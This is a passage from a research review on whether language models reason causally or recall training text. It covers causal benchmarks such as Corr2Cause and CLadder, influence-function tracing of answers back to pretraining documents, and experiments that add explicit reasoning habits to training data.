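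In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025), a team led by Yuan He at Oxford tested models including OLMo2-32B on facts that mean the same in either order, such as "Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raúl Maradona" and the same sentence with the names swapped. Models often accepted one order more readily than the other, and the preference followed how often the names occurred in Dolma, according to Ai2, which develops OLMo. Both sentences state the same fact, so the preference can't come from a difference in difficulty.

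Causes and effects can't be swapped in this way, but researchers could run a similar test with paraphrases. They could choose a causal claim that appears often in the corpus in one wording and rarely in another, and ask a model about it in both. The rare wording should hurt the model's answers much more if it has only memorized sentences than if it has learned the causal link itself.

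## Tests on causal problems the training text could not have answered

A model that answers causal questions only from memory should do no better than guessing when its training text doesn't state the answer. Researchers have tested this with events after a model's training data ended, with invented stories and renamed variables, and with formal problems whose answer follows from the premises alone. A high score on such questions would rule out the strict "causal parrot" view, but a low score is harder to interpret because a question can be hard for other reasons.

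Many of the best-known scores date from 2023 and 2024. They help explain how the tests work, but newer models do far better on several of the tests.

### News from after the training cutoff

Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested four models on news that was too recent to be in their training text. The models' training data ended between September 2021 and August 2023, and the news came from BBC and *Guardian* articles published from January to April 2024. To create the test, called CausalProbe-2024, OpenAI models turned the articles into multiple-choice questions about causes and effects. For a harder version, GPT-3.5 also made up false cause-and-effect pairs as wrong answers.

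Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, the best of the four, correctly answered 76% of the easier questions and 69% of the harder ones. It scored 99% on COPA, a test of everyday causes that uses text from before 2011. Meta's LLaMA 2 7B scored 75% on COPA, but 62% on the easier new questions and 57% on the harder ones. Chi and colleagues conclude that the models mostly retrieve causal knowledge and cannot reason to new causal conclusions.

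The drop is weak evidence for that, because the tests differ in more than age. COPA offers two short options, while the harder CausalProbe questions include deliberately misleading ones. Any mistakes in GPT-3.5's answer key would also lower every model's score. A fairer comparison would use the same procedure on articles from before the training cutoff. (Chi and colleagues also ran a statistical check for training data, but they treated text that the models predicted better as fresher. Such checks usually work the other way round, so the publication dates are the better guarantee.)

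A new event doesn't have to involve a new causal link. If a storm closed a railway in March 2024, a model could infer the cause from what older articles say about storms and railways. CausalProbe also includes a background passage with each question, and that passage may state the cause outright.

Tests like this also become outdated, since articles from early 2024 may well be in the training text of current models. *COLD* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2024) lists an older test, CRAB, which has about 2,700 pairs of real-world events. CRAB can rule out recall only for models trained before those events happened.

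### Cakes, buses and base models

Joshi and colleagues' own test, COLD, covers five everyday activities: baking a cake, shopping for groceries, planting a tree, and travelling by bus or train. The team built a causal graph of 20 to 33 events for each activity from crowd workers' step-by-step descriptions. Each question gives one event and offers two others, one of which is its cause or effect. For example, the event might be turning off the oven, and the two possible causes might be going to the store for ingredients and heating the oven.

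COLD combines different wordings of the same events to produce 9.5 million questions, far too many to memorize one by one. But its five graphs contain at most 1,674 pairs of events, and many web pages explain how to bake a cake, one of the activities covered. A model could therefore still answer by recalling causal links from its training text.

The test is useful mainly because most of the models Joshi and colleagues tried were base models. Google's Gemma 7B averaged 78% across the activities and Meta's Llama 3 8B averaged 76%, compared with 92% for five graduate students on a sample of 100 questions. So a model can learn to answer most questions of this kind from pretraining alone. The older GPT-J scored 50%, the same as guessing, but it may just have had trouble with the format, which requires a model to reply with the letter of an option.

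Scores fell significantly on a version of the test in which the wrong answer could fit the order of events but not the causal graph. The models had apparently relied partly on which event usually comes first.

### Stories that contradict what a model knows

A causal link can also appear for the first time in the prompt. In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave models short stories and asked whether one event had caused another. In one story, a stressful job makes a woman lose sleep, the lack of sleep makes her cheerful, and her cheerfulness sharpens her mind. The job therefore makes her happier, contrary to what common knowledge suggests.

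For a more realistic version, the team took chains of causes from CauseNet, the graph of causal claims from the web, and joined up real web sentences that stated each link. In 100 of the stories, the chain implied something that OpenAI's GPT-4o considered atypical, such as streambank erosion leading to higher prices. Another 100 stories agreed with what it knew. GPT-4o's accuracy was as follows:

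| How GPT-4o answered | Story agrees with its knowledge | Story contradicts its knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 91% | 52% |
| After reasoning step by step | 89% | 58% |
| By first writing out the causal chain | 98% | 93% |

In the last row, GPT-4o only arranged the events into a chain, and software used the chain to find the answer. The model could evidently extract the structure of the story, but it often relied on memorized information when asked directly. However, the prompt for the chain stated that all the events formed a single chain, which reveals much of the answer.

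The 52% may also make the reasoning look worse than it is. CauseNet's chains include one from lightning to fire to damage to cancer, and a reader who has seen three sentences from unrelated web pages could reasonably deny that lightning causes cancer.

Yamin and colleagues found that GPT-4o also struggled when a story mentioned effects before their causes. More complicated causal structures reduced its performance much less. These included forks, in which one event causes several others, and colliders, in which several events cause the same one. In one example, heavy rain causes both a power cut and flooded streets (a fork), which both cause a traffic jam (a collider).

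GPT-4o's recall was strong enough to override an answer that was in the prompt. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and models trained to reason at length may handle such conflicts better.

### A formal problem worked by hand

Corr2Cause avoids real-world knowledge altogether. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, generated more than 200,000 problems about two to six variables with letters for names. Each problem lists which variables correlate and which are independent, and then states a causal hypothesis. The hypothesis is valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the list. Here is an invented problem in the same style:

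> There are four variables, A, B, C and D, and no other variable affects more than one of them. Every pair is correlated except A and B, which are independent. A and D are independent given C, and so are B and D. The hypothesis is that C directly causes D.

"Independent given C" means that once we know C, learning A tells us nothing more about D. The standard way to solve such problems is the PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour:

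1. Draw a line between every pair of variables, which makes six lines.
2. Erase the line between any two variables that are independent, either outright or given another variable. This removes A–B, A–D and B–D, and leaves A–C, B–C and C–D.
3. Look for common effects. A and B are both connected to C but not to each other. If C caused either of them, A and B would correlate. They don't, so both must be causes of C.
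4. Work out the remaining direction. If D caused C, then A and D would be separate causes of C and would not correlate. They do correlate, so C causes D.

The hypothesis is valid. If A were rain, B a blocked drain, C a flooded cellar and D a water alarm, the answer would be obvious without these steps, which is why Jin and colleagues used letters.

Leaving out B changes the answer, because we know only that A, C and D all correlate and that A and D are independent given C. A could cause C and C cause D, D could cause C and C cause A, or C could cause both A and D. C causes D in only two of these three cases, so the hypothesis is invalid.

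### Corr2Cause scores from 2023 to 2025

About 15% of the hypotheses in the test set are valid, so a model can get about 85% right by always answering "invalid". Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which here combines precision (the share of a model's "valid" answers that are correct) with recall (the share of valid hypotheses that it labels "valid"). But a model can still score 26.4 on F1 by always answering "valid".

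| Answers from | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "valid" | 15.2 | 100 | 26.4 |
| LLaMA-7B (base model) | 15.5 | 99.4 | 26.8 |
| GPT-3 Davinci (base model) | 16.6 | 86.6 | 27.8 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 20.9 | 47.7 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | 53.3 | 81.8 | 64.6 |
| OpenAI o3-mini, one prompt | 70.2 | 62.8 | 66.3 |
| OpenAI o3-mini, four prompts | 90.9 | 77.8 | 83.8 |

The two base models answered "valid" almost every time, and GPT-4 was only slightly better. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025), the source of the last three rows, tested models trained to reason at length before answering. With a separate prompt for each of the algorithm's four stages, o3-mini answered 95% of the problems correctly. It is a small model from early 2025, so the best current models would probably do better.

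Even the single prompt named the PC algorithm and listed its stages. The scores therefore measure how well the models carry out a known method, not whether they would use it without being told to.

Training a model on thousands of examples works less well than giving it a method. After such training, GPT-3 Davinci reached an F1 score of 85.5, but its score fell to 47.0 when Jin and colleagues renamed the variables by reversing the alphabet, so that A became Z and B became Y. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, led five models through the algorithm one question at a time. This improved the models' scores, and the improvement held when the variable names and the wording changed.

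### CLadder and its shortcuts

CLadder, another test from 2023, has yes-or-no questions on all three of Pearl's levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Software creates a causal model, computes the correct answer and turns the problem into a short story with probabilities. Some stories use nonsense words, as in "zory affects gwet", so that knowledge of the world doesn't help. GPT-4 originally scored 70% overall and 62% on counterfactuals, as Vamosi and Forkert report in *CRAwDAD* (2025). On the same test, the open reasoning model Qwen3-32B scored 84%, and 89% after debating its answers with a second model.

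In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions with the CLadder software. They compared language models with a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees. The forest used only surface features of each question, such as its length, a few of its probabilities and whether it contained words like "increase".

| Answers from | Accuracy |
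|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.5, without extended reasoning | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% |
| Random forest | 86.8% |

The random forest did so well because the software generates questions in predictable ways. Many questions ask whether an action would make an outcome more likely, and comparing the first two probabilities in the text nearly always gives the right answer.

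Other questions are about collider bias. For example, talent and hard work both help students get into an elite university, so the less talented students who get in tend to have worked harder, even though talent doesn't affect how hard anyone works. Working this out takes some thought, but in CLadder the answer is always "no" if the question is whether one thing affects the other, and "yes" if the question is whether it does not.

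Clarke and colleagues argue that language models have most likely learned such patterns from the many public copies of CLadder. They cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked. When they deleted the causal graph and background from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. The models still answered 61–71% of the questions correctly when one or all of the probabilities were deleted.

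These experiments show that a high CLadder score doesn't prove formal causal reasoning, but they don't show that the models used the shortcuts. A careful person who had to answer "yes" or "no" to a question with missing information would also guess from what was left. And the pattern of errors doesn't fit the explanation very well:

- The shortcut for collider bias is the simplest of all, and the random forest got every one of those questions right. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, got only 70% right even with reasoning.
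- On one type of counterfactual question, the random forest scored 49%, no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94%.
- Reasoning at length raised GPT-5.5's overall score by 13 points, although a memorized pattern should work without it.

Small open models did exceed 94% after training on 16,000 CLadder questions, so there may be subtler patterns that the random forest missed.

Clarke and colleagues also report that models which do well on CLadder score close to 50% on CounterBench, a similar test of counterfactuals with abstract variable names. The random forest scored 79%. They take the models' low scores as a failure to generalize, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally badly, which is odd given how far apart they are on other tests. Something about CounterBench or the prompt, which required a one-word answer, may be responsible.

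### Scores on newer tests

The results of the 2026 tests described at the start are harder to explain by shortcuts or leaks. On the more realistic exam in *CausalDS*, GPT-6 Astra had a pass rate of 96%, compared with 73–79% for the next three models, which were from the GLM, Gemini and DeepSeek families. Leban and colleagues also report that GPT-6 Astra passed 94% of tasks on all three attempts, while the other three models did so on 65–68%.

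Recall of answers cannot explain results like these, or the same model's perfect score on the fixed problems in *Causal Discovery Bench*.

Models have largely solved COPA and CLadder, although it is unclear what the high CLadder scores mean. They had nearly solved Corr2Cause by 2025. The best model has also nearly solved CausalDS, but its competitors have not.

### Learned methods and later training

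Even a model that succeeds on these tests could have learned the method from text. Textbooks have described the PC algorithm for decades, and tutorials and code for it are easy to find online. If a model uses the algorithm to solve a new Corr2Cause problem, that is what the procedure explanation predicts. A test that supported the inference explanation would need problems for which nobody has written down a method, and it is hard to be sure that no such method exists in text.

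The skill may also come from something other than human text. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar compared Llama 3.3 70B with a version retrained to reason using output from DeepSeek-R1. They picked about 100 problems on which the original made at least one mistake in the first stage of the PC algorithm, and the retrained version got that stage right every time. Its reasoning returned to individual links repeatedly, with phrases like "Wait" and "Hold on".

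Both versions had the same pretraining, so the difference must come from the later training on model-written text. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it leaves out the problems the original model solved. The later training may have taught the model to use skills it already had from pretraining.

Base models are the best evidence on that point, but the ones in these tests are old, and most are small. They could answer most of COLD's questions about cakes and buses, yet they failed completely at Corr2Cause. Human text may teach everyday causal links well and formal causal reasoning badly, or the models may have been too weak to learn formal reasoning. The models may also have misunderstood the task, since base models aren't trained to follow instructions.

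A better experiment would start with a recent base model whose pretraining corpus is public. Researchers could show it a few worked examples, give it new problems in the style of Corr2Cause, and repeat the test after each stage of later training. If the base model already did well, the skill would have to come from its pretraining text. If the score rose only after training with rewards for correct answers, much of the skill would come from that training.

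## Tracing a model's reasoning back to training documents

When a model solves a new problem, it may have learned the method from its training text, but the answer alone doesn't show which documents it learned from. Researchers can estimate which documents made the answer more likely. If the model did learn a method, many of these documents should demonstrate it and also influence the model's answers to other questions of the same type.

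### How influence functions work

Researchers can measure a document's effect directly by removing it from the corpus, training the model again and comparing the two models' answers. This requires one training run per document, which is impractical for a large corpus. An influence function uses a single trained model to estimate how an answer would change if one document had been given slightly more weight in training.

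The calculation uses gradients. The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, lists how fast it changes as each of the model's parameters increases. When the average training loss is at its lowest point, its gradient is zero. If a document x then gets a small extra weight ε, the lowest point moves by some small amount Δ, to where the pull of the document and the pull of the whole corpus cancel out:

HΔ + ε∇L(x, θ) = 0, so Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(x, θ)

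Here θ stands for the parameters and L(x, θ) for the model's loss on the document. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient of the average loss changes as the parameters move. If f(θ) is the log-probability of the answer, the document's influence is the change in f per unit of extra weight:

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

The inverse Hessian is needed because the rest of the corpus constrains some parameters more tightly than others. If the loss curves 100 times as sharply along one parameter as along another, and a document's gradient is equally large along both, the document will move the first parameter only a hundredth as far as the second. It will therefore mostly affect answers that depend on the second.

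For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian has 49 billion billion entries, far too many to compute. A common approximation, EK-FAC, treats the network's layers as independent and ignores changes to the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. The derivation also holds only roughly, because training usually stops before the loss reaches its lowest point. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore interprets influence as the model's response to extra weight on a sentence, not as a direct prediction of what retraining without it would do.

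*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods by fine-tuning 400 copies of GPT-2, a small model, on different subsets of the data and checking how well each method predicted the results. The rank correlation between predicted and actual results was only 0.26 for EK-FAC, but 0.98 for MAGIC, which traces the effect of each example back through every step of training. However, MAGIC needs the intermediate states of the training run, and developers often release only the final model.

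### Eighty questions and five million documents

Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Ranking the whole corpus for one question would have taken about as much compute as pretraining, so they sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens, spread evenly over the training run.

Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions. Half the reasoning questions involved finding the slope of a line through two points. The other half were two-step arithmetic problems like (7 − 4) × 7 for the smaller model and equations like 5x + 21 = 91 for the larger one. The models wrote out their steps, and the influence scores cover the whole written answer.

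A document with a raw score of 1 raises the log-probability of the answer by 1, which makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely. To compare long and short answers, Ruis and colleagues divided each raw score by the answer's −log p. An answer with a probability of 5% has a −log p of about 3, so a document that adds 0.3 to the answer's log-probability gets a divided score of 0.1.

They then tested whether documents that influenced one answer also influenced another, by correlating all 5 million scores for each pair of questions. In the smaller model, the average correlation was 0.32 for slope questions and 0.06 for factual questions. In the larger model, it was 0.03 for factual questions. As a control, they used questions that look like reasoning problems but include the answer, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" In the smaller model, the scores for these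 questions had an average correlation of 0.05 with those for the real slope questions.

For each type of question, the next table shows how many pairs of that type had a higher correlation than any pair Ruis and colleagues found between that type and other questions.

| Model and question type | Pairs above that level | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 35 billion, slopes | 138 of 190 | 73% |
| 7 billion, slopes | 120 of 190 | 63% |
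| 7 billion, arithmetic | 84 of 190 | 44% |
| 35 billion, equations | 34 of 190 | 18% |
| 7 billion, facts | 5 of 780 | 0.6% |
| 35 billion, facts | 0 of 780 | 0% |

The slope results are what the procedure explanation predicts. Ruis and colleagues accept that the correlations for equations come mainly from more superficial similarities.

Individual documents also influenced reasoning answers less than factual ones, relative to −log p, and the amount of influence varied less from question to question. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models draw on a broader set of documents when they reason. In the larger model, however, the top-ranked documents accounted for a slightly greater share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts. The researchers expected the opposite and note that this result could be noise.

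### Answers, worksheets and code

Ruis and colleagues also looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01% of the sample. They found the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the question about the tallest mountain, the top document was a trivia list that included both the question and the answer. They found complete answers to reasoning questions only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one, even though they accepted answers whose steps were in separate documents.

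This is good evidence against recall only if the sample contained the answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found answers to single steps in documents outside the top 500. For the slopes and equations, they found answers to only three steps. The sample may have contained few of those answers, in which case their absence from the top 500 is weak evidence against recall.

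Memorization could also explain the arithmetic result. Thousands of documents may state that 7 − 4 = 3, so a model could have memorized it without any single document mattering much. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) experimented with invented facts and found that redundancy consistently makes a fact harder to trace to its source. Memorization is a less plausible explanation for the slope questions, since fewer pages would contain worked subtractions like 62 − 19.

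The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed how to do something. One worksheet with worked solutions to order-of-operations problems ranked in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. For the slope questions, a method for calculating the slope, written in code or mathematics, appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One example is a JavaScript function that computes (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1) and then the equation of the line.

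Code was prominent more generally. For the smaller model, documents from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, were 50 times as common among the 50 most influential documents for reasoning questions as in the training data. For the larger model, they were 62 times as common. Other code was about twice as common as expected over much of the ranking.

Two further results make it less clear that code teaches models to reason. Code was also over-represented among the documents that made the correct reasoning steps less likely, and both StackExchange and other code were over-represented for the control questions, which require no reasoning. Code evidently has a strong effect on answers of this kind, but this may be partly because of how the answers are formatted.

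### Method or layout?

Two answers to slope questions that differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.55 for another pair that reached the same result, −22, by the same method, but with fewer line breaks in one answer. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that formatting explains some of the correlations. Their control questions don't fully rule out formatting as the main cause, because the control answers were shorter and had fewer steps to lay out.

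Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) varied content and format separately in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*. They wrote the questions from five tests in seven answer formats, such as true or false, multiple choice and JSON (a structured data format), and compared the gradients. Gradients for different tests in the same format had a similarity of about 0.4 after correction for noise, while the similarity for the same test in two different kinds of format was about zero. The pattern held for eight models and from early in pretraining onwards.

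That is a serious challenge to the idea that gradients show which skills a document teaches. It doesn't refute Ruis and colleagues, though, because Kim and colleagues studied short answers of the kind used in fine-tuning, didn't use the Hessian, and note that tracing pretraining documents is a different problem. The slope documents are also hard to explain by layout, since a JavaScript function looks nothing like a numbered explanation in English, and the main thing they share is the formula.

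In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of how far the rankings produced by influence functions can be trusted. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. For questions that only the model trained on the full text got right, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences near the top.

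The results varied widely. Up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the pattern in "There are few cars". At most 30% contained a reflexive, as in "The boy hurt himself", and a plain keyword search did much better. At most 35% contained the fact being traced. With Wikipedia as the training text, about two thirds of the top-ranked sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names.

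Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "himself" fits after "the boy hurt". But if influence functions often miss the sentences that taught a fact, then not finding an answer in the top 500 is weak evidence that the model didn't learn from it. The difference between facts and reasoning is more informative, since Ruis and colleagues used the same method for both.

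Ruis and colleagues also found that the average correlation between the two Command R models' scores was only 0.02 on the 36 questions both models answered, which is a further reason for caution. They suggest that the larger model relies on very different, more abstractly related documents. Another possible explanation is that the scores depend heavily on chance features of each trained network.

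### Hard maths, easy code and the word "wait"

Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, traced reasoning to fine-tuning examples instead of pretraining documents. They began with the base model Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on short solutions to maths and coding problems. Maths examples had the most influence on maths answers and code examples on code answers, but each also helped with the other. The harder maths problems helped most with both maths and coding.

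Kou and colleagues then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 17,000 long reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1. Hard maths problems again helped with both maths and coding, while easy coding problems helped most with coding. They therefore replaced the easy maths problems with hard ones and the hard coding problems with easy ones, and fine-tuned the model again.

| Training examples | AIME 2024 (maths) | MATH500 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) |
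|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 10.0% | 77.2% | 33.8% |
| Harder maths, easier code | 20.0% | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| Easier maths, harder code | 13.0% | 76.4% | 30.0% |

The doubled AIME score reflects a gain of only three problems, from three to six, in a competition with 30 problems a year. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the new mix raised the AIME score by three points and the other two scores by at most 0.2.

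In its reasoning traces, DeepSeek-R1 often tries another approach after reaching a correct answer. When Kou and colleagues cut those passages from the training examples, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 77.2% to 73.8% on MATH500 and from 33.8% to 32.0% on LiveCodeBench. A writer would usually leave such passages out of a published solution.

In the maths traces, the most influential tokens were often connecting words such as "wait", "however", "hence" and "therefore". A count of causal connectives would include some of these, but in a maths solution "therefore" introduces a conclusion, not an effect. In code, the most influential tokens were mostly headings and syntax.

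### Searching for exact wording

Another way to trace an answer is to look for its exact words in the training text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for Ai2's open OLMo models. The tool uses an index that sorts every position in 4.6 trillion tokens by the text that follows, much as a dictionary sorts words. Tracing a typical answer takes about 4.5 seconds. When OLMo solved a competition problem, the tool found one of the model's calculations, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the post-training data.

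Liu and colleagues warn that a match like that doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The tool is also much better at finding wording a model has recalled than methods it has learned. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables and functions. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens but fell far behind another method on those longer than 15. A model that had learned a procedure and applied it to new variables would produce few exact matches.

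*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used *OLMoTrace* to study moral questions, which are closer to everyday causal reasoning than questions about slopes are. Of the documents that matched OLMo's English answers, 96.4% came from pretraining and 2.8% from post-training. But post-training text makes up only about 0.035% of the tokens, so its share of the matches is about 80 times its share of the text. One likely reason is that post-training examples contain explanations in the same style as the model's answers.

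### From slopes to causes

Apart from that case study, tracing studies have covered mathematics, code, facts and grammar. Kou and colleagues leave commonsense reasoning to future work, and Ruis and colleagues call for tests of other kinds of reasoning. Their findings favour the procedure explanation for simple mathematics, most clearly for slopes, but models may handle causal questions differently.

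A model needs one formula and the numbers in the question to find a slope, but to explain a flooded cellar it needs facts about drains and water meters as well as a way to rule out causes. It could recall the facts from pages about plumbing and learn the method from troubleshooting guides on any subject. It might also learn part of the method from text that isn't about the world. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models that trained first on abstract data generated by algorithms did better on two tests of commonsense reasoning.

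Influence functions could help show whether a model diagnoses faults by a general method, by recalling known causes, or by inference from structure that its training text leaves unstated. Researchers could give an open model faults in boilers, bicycles and printers that can all be diagnosed by the same process of elimination. The same guides should rank high for all three machines if the model learned a general method, while different documents should rank high for each machine if it was recalling causes. Inference from unstated structure would be harder to recognize, but it might show up as weak influence from many plain descriptions of events. The questions would need varied layouts so that researchers don't mistake a shared format for a shared method. Quirke and colleagues' Bergson and another open library, *dattri-LLM* (2026), provide the software for this kind of study.

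Influence scores measure how documents affect the probability of the model's exact words, not whether its answer is correct. The two are related, at least in fine-tuning. Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading questions, some of which required counting or arithmetic. When they repeated the fine-tuning without the 2,000 most influential examples, the model answered 38% of the test questions correctly, compared with 57% when they removed 2,000 examples at random. Nobody has run the same check on the pretraining of a model that size.

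The slope results also suggest that a model may need little text to learn a method. Ruis and colleagues found 20 documents that showed how to calculate a slope and ranked in the top 100 for at least one question. That is 0.0004% of the 5 million documents sampled, though others that taught the method may have ranked lower. At the same rate, a corpus of ten trillion tokens would contain about 80,000 such documents. If guides to finding causes are equally rare, the corpus would still contain tens of thousands of them.

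## Changing how much explicit reasoning the training text contains

Varshney and colleagues found that models do better at maths after training on documents with deeper reasoning, but such documents also tend to contain more mathematics. A stronger test is to add reasoning to the training text, or remove it, and train the model again. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, because the researcher sets the amount of reasoning and can try to keep everything else the same.

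Both versions of the training text must have the same number of tokens, because more training usually helps, and must cover the same subject matter. Their format should match too, since a model trained on thousands of worked answers will more easily produce one in a test. The same writer should produce both versions, because a language model usually writes the added reasoning in these experiments and can add facts and methods that the original page lacked.

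These conditions can conflict. If the added reasoning doubles the length of every document, a model with a fixed token budget trains on only half as many documents.

### Why one model improved at a puzzle and another didn't

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, compared two 3-billion-parameter base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

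Both models went through the same reinforcement learning. They wrote four answers to each problem, a program rewarded the correct ones, and training made answers like those more probable. Both started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues traced the gap to four behaviors: checking a result, backtracking from an approach that fails, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. The homeowner's note about the flooded cellar contains the first two. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama did. Even the far larger Llama-3.1-70B rarely backtracked.

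Reinforcement learning can only strengthen habits that already appear in a model's answers. The whole run used 256 problems per step and produced about 256,000 answers. If a model backtracked in one answer out of a thousand, about 256 of those answers would contain backtracking, and only some of them would be correct. At a rate of one in a million, there would probably be none.

To test this explanation, the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed the habits, and fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of them before the reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen. When the team removed the reasoning or replaced it with placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at 30–35%, so the extra length alone didn't help.

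Solutions with wrong answers worked just as well, provided they showed the right habits, such as checking and backtracking. Llama can't have benefited by memorizing correct solutions, because that set contained none. But the reinforcement learning that followed did reward correct answers, so Llama may have learned the habits from the wrong solutions and then learned from the rewards which attempts to keep.

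### Backtracking and checking on mathematical web pages

Gandhi and colleagues also had a larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B, count these habits in 200,000 random documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages used for pretraining. Backtracking and checking were infrequent, even in this mathematical text.

This count is the most direct evidence so far that people seldom publish their failed attempts. But it comes from one classifier, and when a kind of text is rare, even a small rate of false positives can badly distort the total. The count also covers only mathematics, and a forum for car mechanics might contain more backtracking than a page of proofs.

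The team then used the classifier to build two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, an enriched set from documents with the habits and a control set from documents that showed little sign of them. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote both sets in the same format, with a question, the thinking and an answer. After further pretraining on the enriched set, Llama improved under reinforcement learning about as much as Qwen had, but it improved little when the control set was used instead.

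This comparison holds the number of tokens, the format, the general subject and the writer constant. Its weakness is that the rewriting instructions called for the four habits only in the enriched set, so some of the backtracking may come from Qwen-2.5-32B rather than from the people who wrote the pages. The experiment shows that text rich in these habits prepares a model for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that the original human pages would have done so.

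The enriched set is also tiny, at less than a millionth the size of a ten-trillion-token corpus. So little text seems unlikely to have taught Llama an entirely new skill. More probably, its pretraining text already contained examples of checking and backtracking, but Llama rarely used them, and the extra text made it use them often enough for the rewards to reinforce them.

In *Reasoning Curriculum*, Pang, Kong and colleagues (2025) similarly hypothesise that pretraining exposes models to these habits in subjects with plenty of text, such as maths. They fine-tuned two models on 10,000 maths solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, trained them on maths with reinforcement learning, and then continued the reinforcement learning on a mixture of maths, science, code, logic, simulation and tables. Leaving out the maths-only stage lowered the average score from 61.3% to 57.7% for Qwen3-4B and from 51.5%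 to 47.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

The habits didn't transfer to everything, since scores on logic puzzles stayed near zero until the training included logic. Having a habit didn't guarantee a good result either. On questions about tables, Qwen scored lower without the maths-only stage, even though it backtracked about as often.

### Web text as compressed thought

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, view web text as the compressed result of a much longer thought process. A person reading a research paper fills in the missing steps, but a model in pretraining sees only the finished text. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026), which reconstructs the thinking behind 1.8 million papers, also notes that finished documents often contain little explanation of the decisions behind them.

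Ruan and colleagues write X for the text and Z for the unstated reasoning behind it, and model the two together:

p(Z, X) = p(Z) p(X | Z)

Here p(Z) is the probability that the writer had those thoughts, and p(X | Z) is the probability of the text given the thoughts. Suppose X is the sentence "I dug out the window well", and it follows "The meter stood still with every tap shut". X may seem unrelated to the sentence before it, but it becomes much easier to predict if Z is the thought that no pipe is leaking and the water must therefore have come from outside.

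Spelling out the thoughts doesn't make the prediction task easier overall, because the model has to predict the thoughts as well. The probability of the text alone is the sum over all the thoughts that could have led to it:

p(X) = Σ p(Z) p(X | Z)

The probability of the text, p(X), is the sum of p(Z, X) over all possible thoughts Z, so p(Z, X) is never larger than p(X). The total penalty for the thoughts and the text is therefore never smaller than the penalty for the text alone. Any benefit from adding the thoughts must come from what the model learns by predicting the steps one at a time.

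Nobody recorded the thoughts behind the text of mathematical web pages, so Ruan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini generate plausible ones. They cut the pages into chunks of about eight sentences and prompted for the background knowledge and reasoning that would lead from the previous text to each chunk. Adding these thoughts expanded the text from 480 million tokens to about 1.6 billion. In training, each thought had an equal probability of appearing before its chunk, to teach the model to use thoughts, or after it, to teach the model to infer them.

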